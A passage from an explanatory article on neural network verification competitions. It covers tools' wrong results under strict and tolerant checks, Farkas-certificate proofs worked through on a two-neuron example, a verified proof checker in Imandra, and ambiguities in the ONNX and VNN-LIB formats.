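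| Tool | Wrong results, strict check | Wrong results, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

In the CIFAR-100 set of 200 problems, NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 problems. Under the strict check, NNV received no penalty and had the highest score on this set. Its developers say that it also uses a statistical method that suits large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees, which probably explains the contradictions. An engineer who saw only the verdict "proved" would not know that it came from a statistical method.

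A tolerance can also make a correct proof look wrong. In the two-neuron network, y never exceeds 2 but equals 2 at (1, 0). A checker that allows an error of one millionth would therefore accept (1, 0) as a counterexample, and a tool that had correctly proved the bound would lose points.

The organisers changed the rule in 2026 for this reason. Ladner and colleagues explain that a counterexample must now meet the input conditions exactly. If the output breaks the specification only when the organisers allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers cannot use it to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

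The wrong results in 2026 included both false proofs and invalid counterexamples. Agate, a new tool, produced invalid counterexamples because of a late bug in the code that wrote them out. Another new tool, ACT, checks for bugs by running the network on sample inputs and confirming that the results fall within its calculated bounds. This test takes little computation and can reveal a bug, but it cannot show that there are none.

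### Proofs that a small program can check

Nobody has to trust a verifier's code if the verifier also outputs a proof that a much simpler program can check. Such proofs are becoming more useful as verifiers' code gets harder to review. Vibecheck, for example, the runner-up in 2026, took two months to build with an AI coding tool.

For ReLU networks, such a proof can consist of the cases the verifier examined, with a Farkas certificate for each. Whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of those constraints gives an obvious contradiction, and the certificate is the list of weights.

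Take the claim that y stays below 2.5 in the two-neuron network. A counterexample would need y to be at least 2.5. In the case where both units are on, it would also have to satisfy five equations, each written with 0 on the right:

- f1 + f2 − y = 0
- b1 − f1 = 0
- b2 − f2 = 0
- x1 + x2 − b1 = 0
- x1 − x2 − b2 = 0

Here b is the sum that enters a unit and f is the unit's output. If we give each equation a weight of 1 and add them up, nearly all the terms cancel, leaving 2·x1 − y = 0. But x1 is at most 1 and y is at least 2.5, so the left side is at most −0.5 and cannot be 0. This case therefore contains no counterexample.

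The complete proof needs three cases:

| Case | Sum that should be 0 | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| First unit off | f1 + f2 − y, with f1 = 0 and f2 ≤ 2 | −0.5 |
| First on, second off | f2 + x1 + x2 − y, with f2 = 0 | −0.5 |
| Both on | 2·x1 − y | −0.5 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, then multiplies, adds and compares. It does not have to solve a linear program or choose which unit to split, which are the complicated parts of a verifier.

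The weights don't have to be exact either. If a solver's rounding changed the fourth equation's weight to 0.999, b1 would no longer cancel completely, but the sum in the last case would still be at most −0.498. A checker that calculates with exact fractions can therefore confirm a proof that the verifier found with rounded numbers.

### What a verified checker establishes

Marabou could already produce such certificates, but the program that checked them was written in C++, used rounded numbers and had not been proved correct. In 2025, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues replaced it with a checker written in Imandra (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*). Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so they could write the checker and prove it correct in the same system. Imandra also calculates with exact numbers. They proved that whenever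 the checker accepts a certificate, the constraints it received have no solution.

The new checker provides extra assurance, but on two sets of problems it took on average about 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as the original verification and checking. A manufacturer could accept this delay for a final proof that goes into an approval file, but probably not for the thousands of trial runs during development.

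The theorem covers only the constraints that reach the checker. If Marabou misread the network file or the specification, the checker could confirm a valid proof about the wrong network or specification. The constraints also describe exact arithmetic, so a certificate for the input (0.0996, 0.9) would correctly confirm that the network rejects it, even though the three-digit computer accepts it. Users also have to trust Imandra itself, though it is a general tool that people use for other proofs too. Desmartin and colleagues cover only networks built from ReLU units and weighted sums, but they expect the method to extend to other piecewise linear units.

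### What the model file leaves open

Engineers usually train a network in one program and export it to a file that other programs can read. The competition uses a common format called ONNX, which lists the network's operations and weights. Both the verifier and the program that runs the network in the product read this file. If they interpret an operation differently, the proof applies to a different network from the one in use. The average pooling bug was a mistake of this kind. The file gave the size and spacing of the patches separately, but the library treated them as always equal.

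An exchange format can also leave out details that affect the result. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* points out that common exchange formats hide most details of the final program, including number formats and optimisations. The competition deals with this by checking counterexamples with one fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdicts reproducible but does not give borderline cases a right answer that holds on every system.

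Specifications had a similar problem. The first version of VNN-LIB, the language the competition uses for them, had no well-defined syntax. Each team wrote its own parser, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers for several programming languages.

A working group called SONNX set out to define a version of the ONNX network format for safety-related systems. It aims to select a limited set of operations and state exactly what each one computes, which inputs it allows and what happens in unusual cases. A verifier's developers and a manufacturer's programmers could then work from the same definition. They would still have to show that their programs follow it. A definition in exact arithmetic would also leave the order of additions open unless it limited the rounding error.
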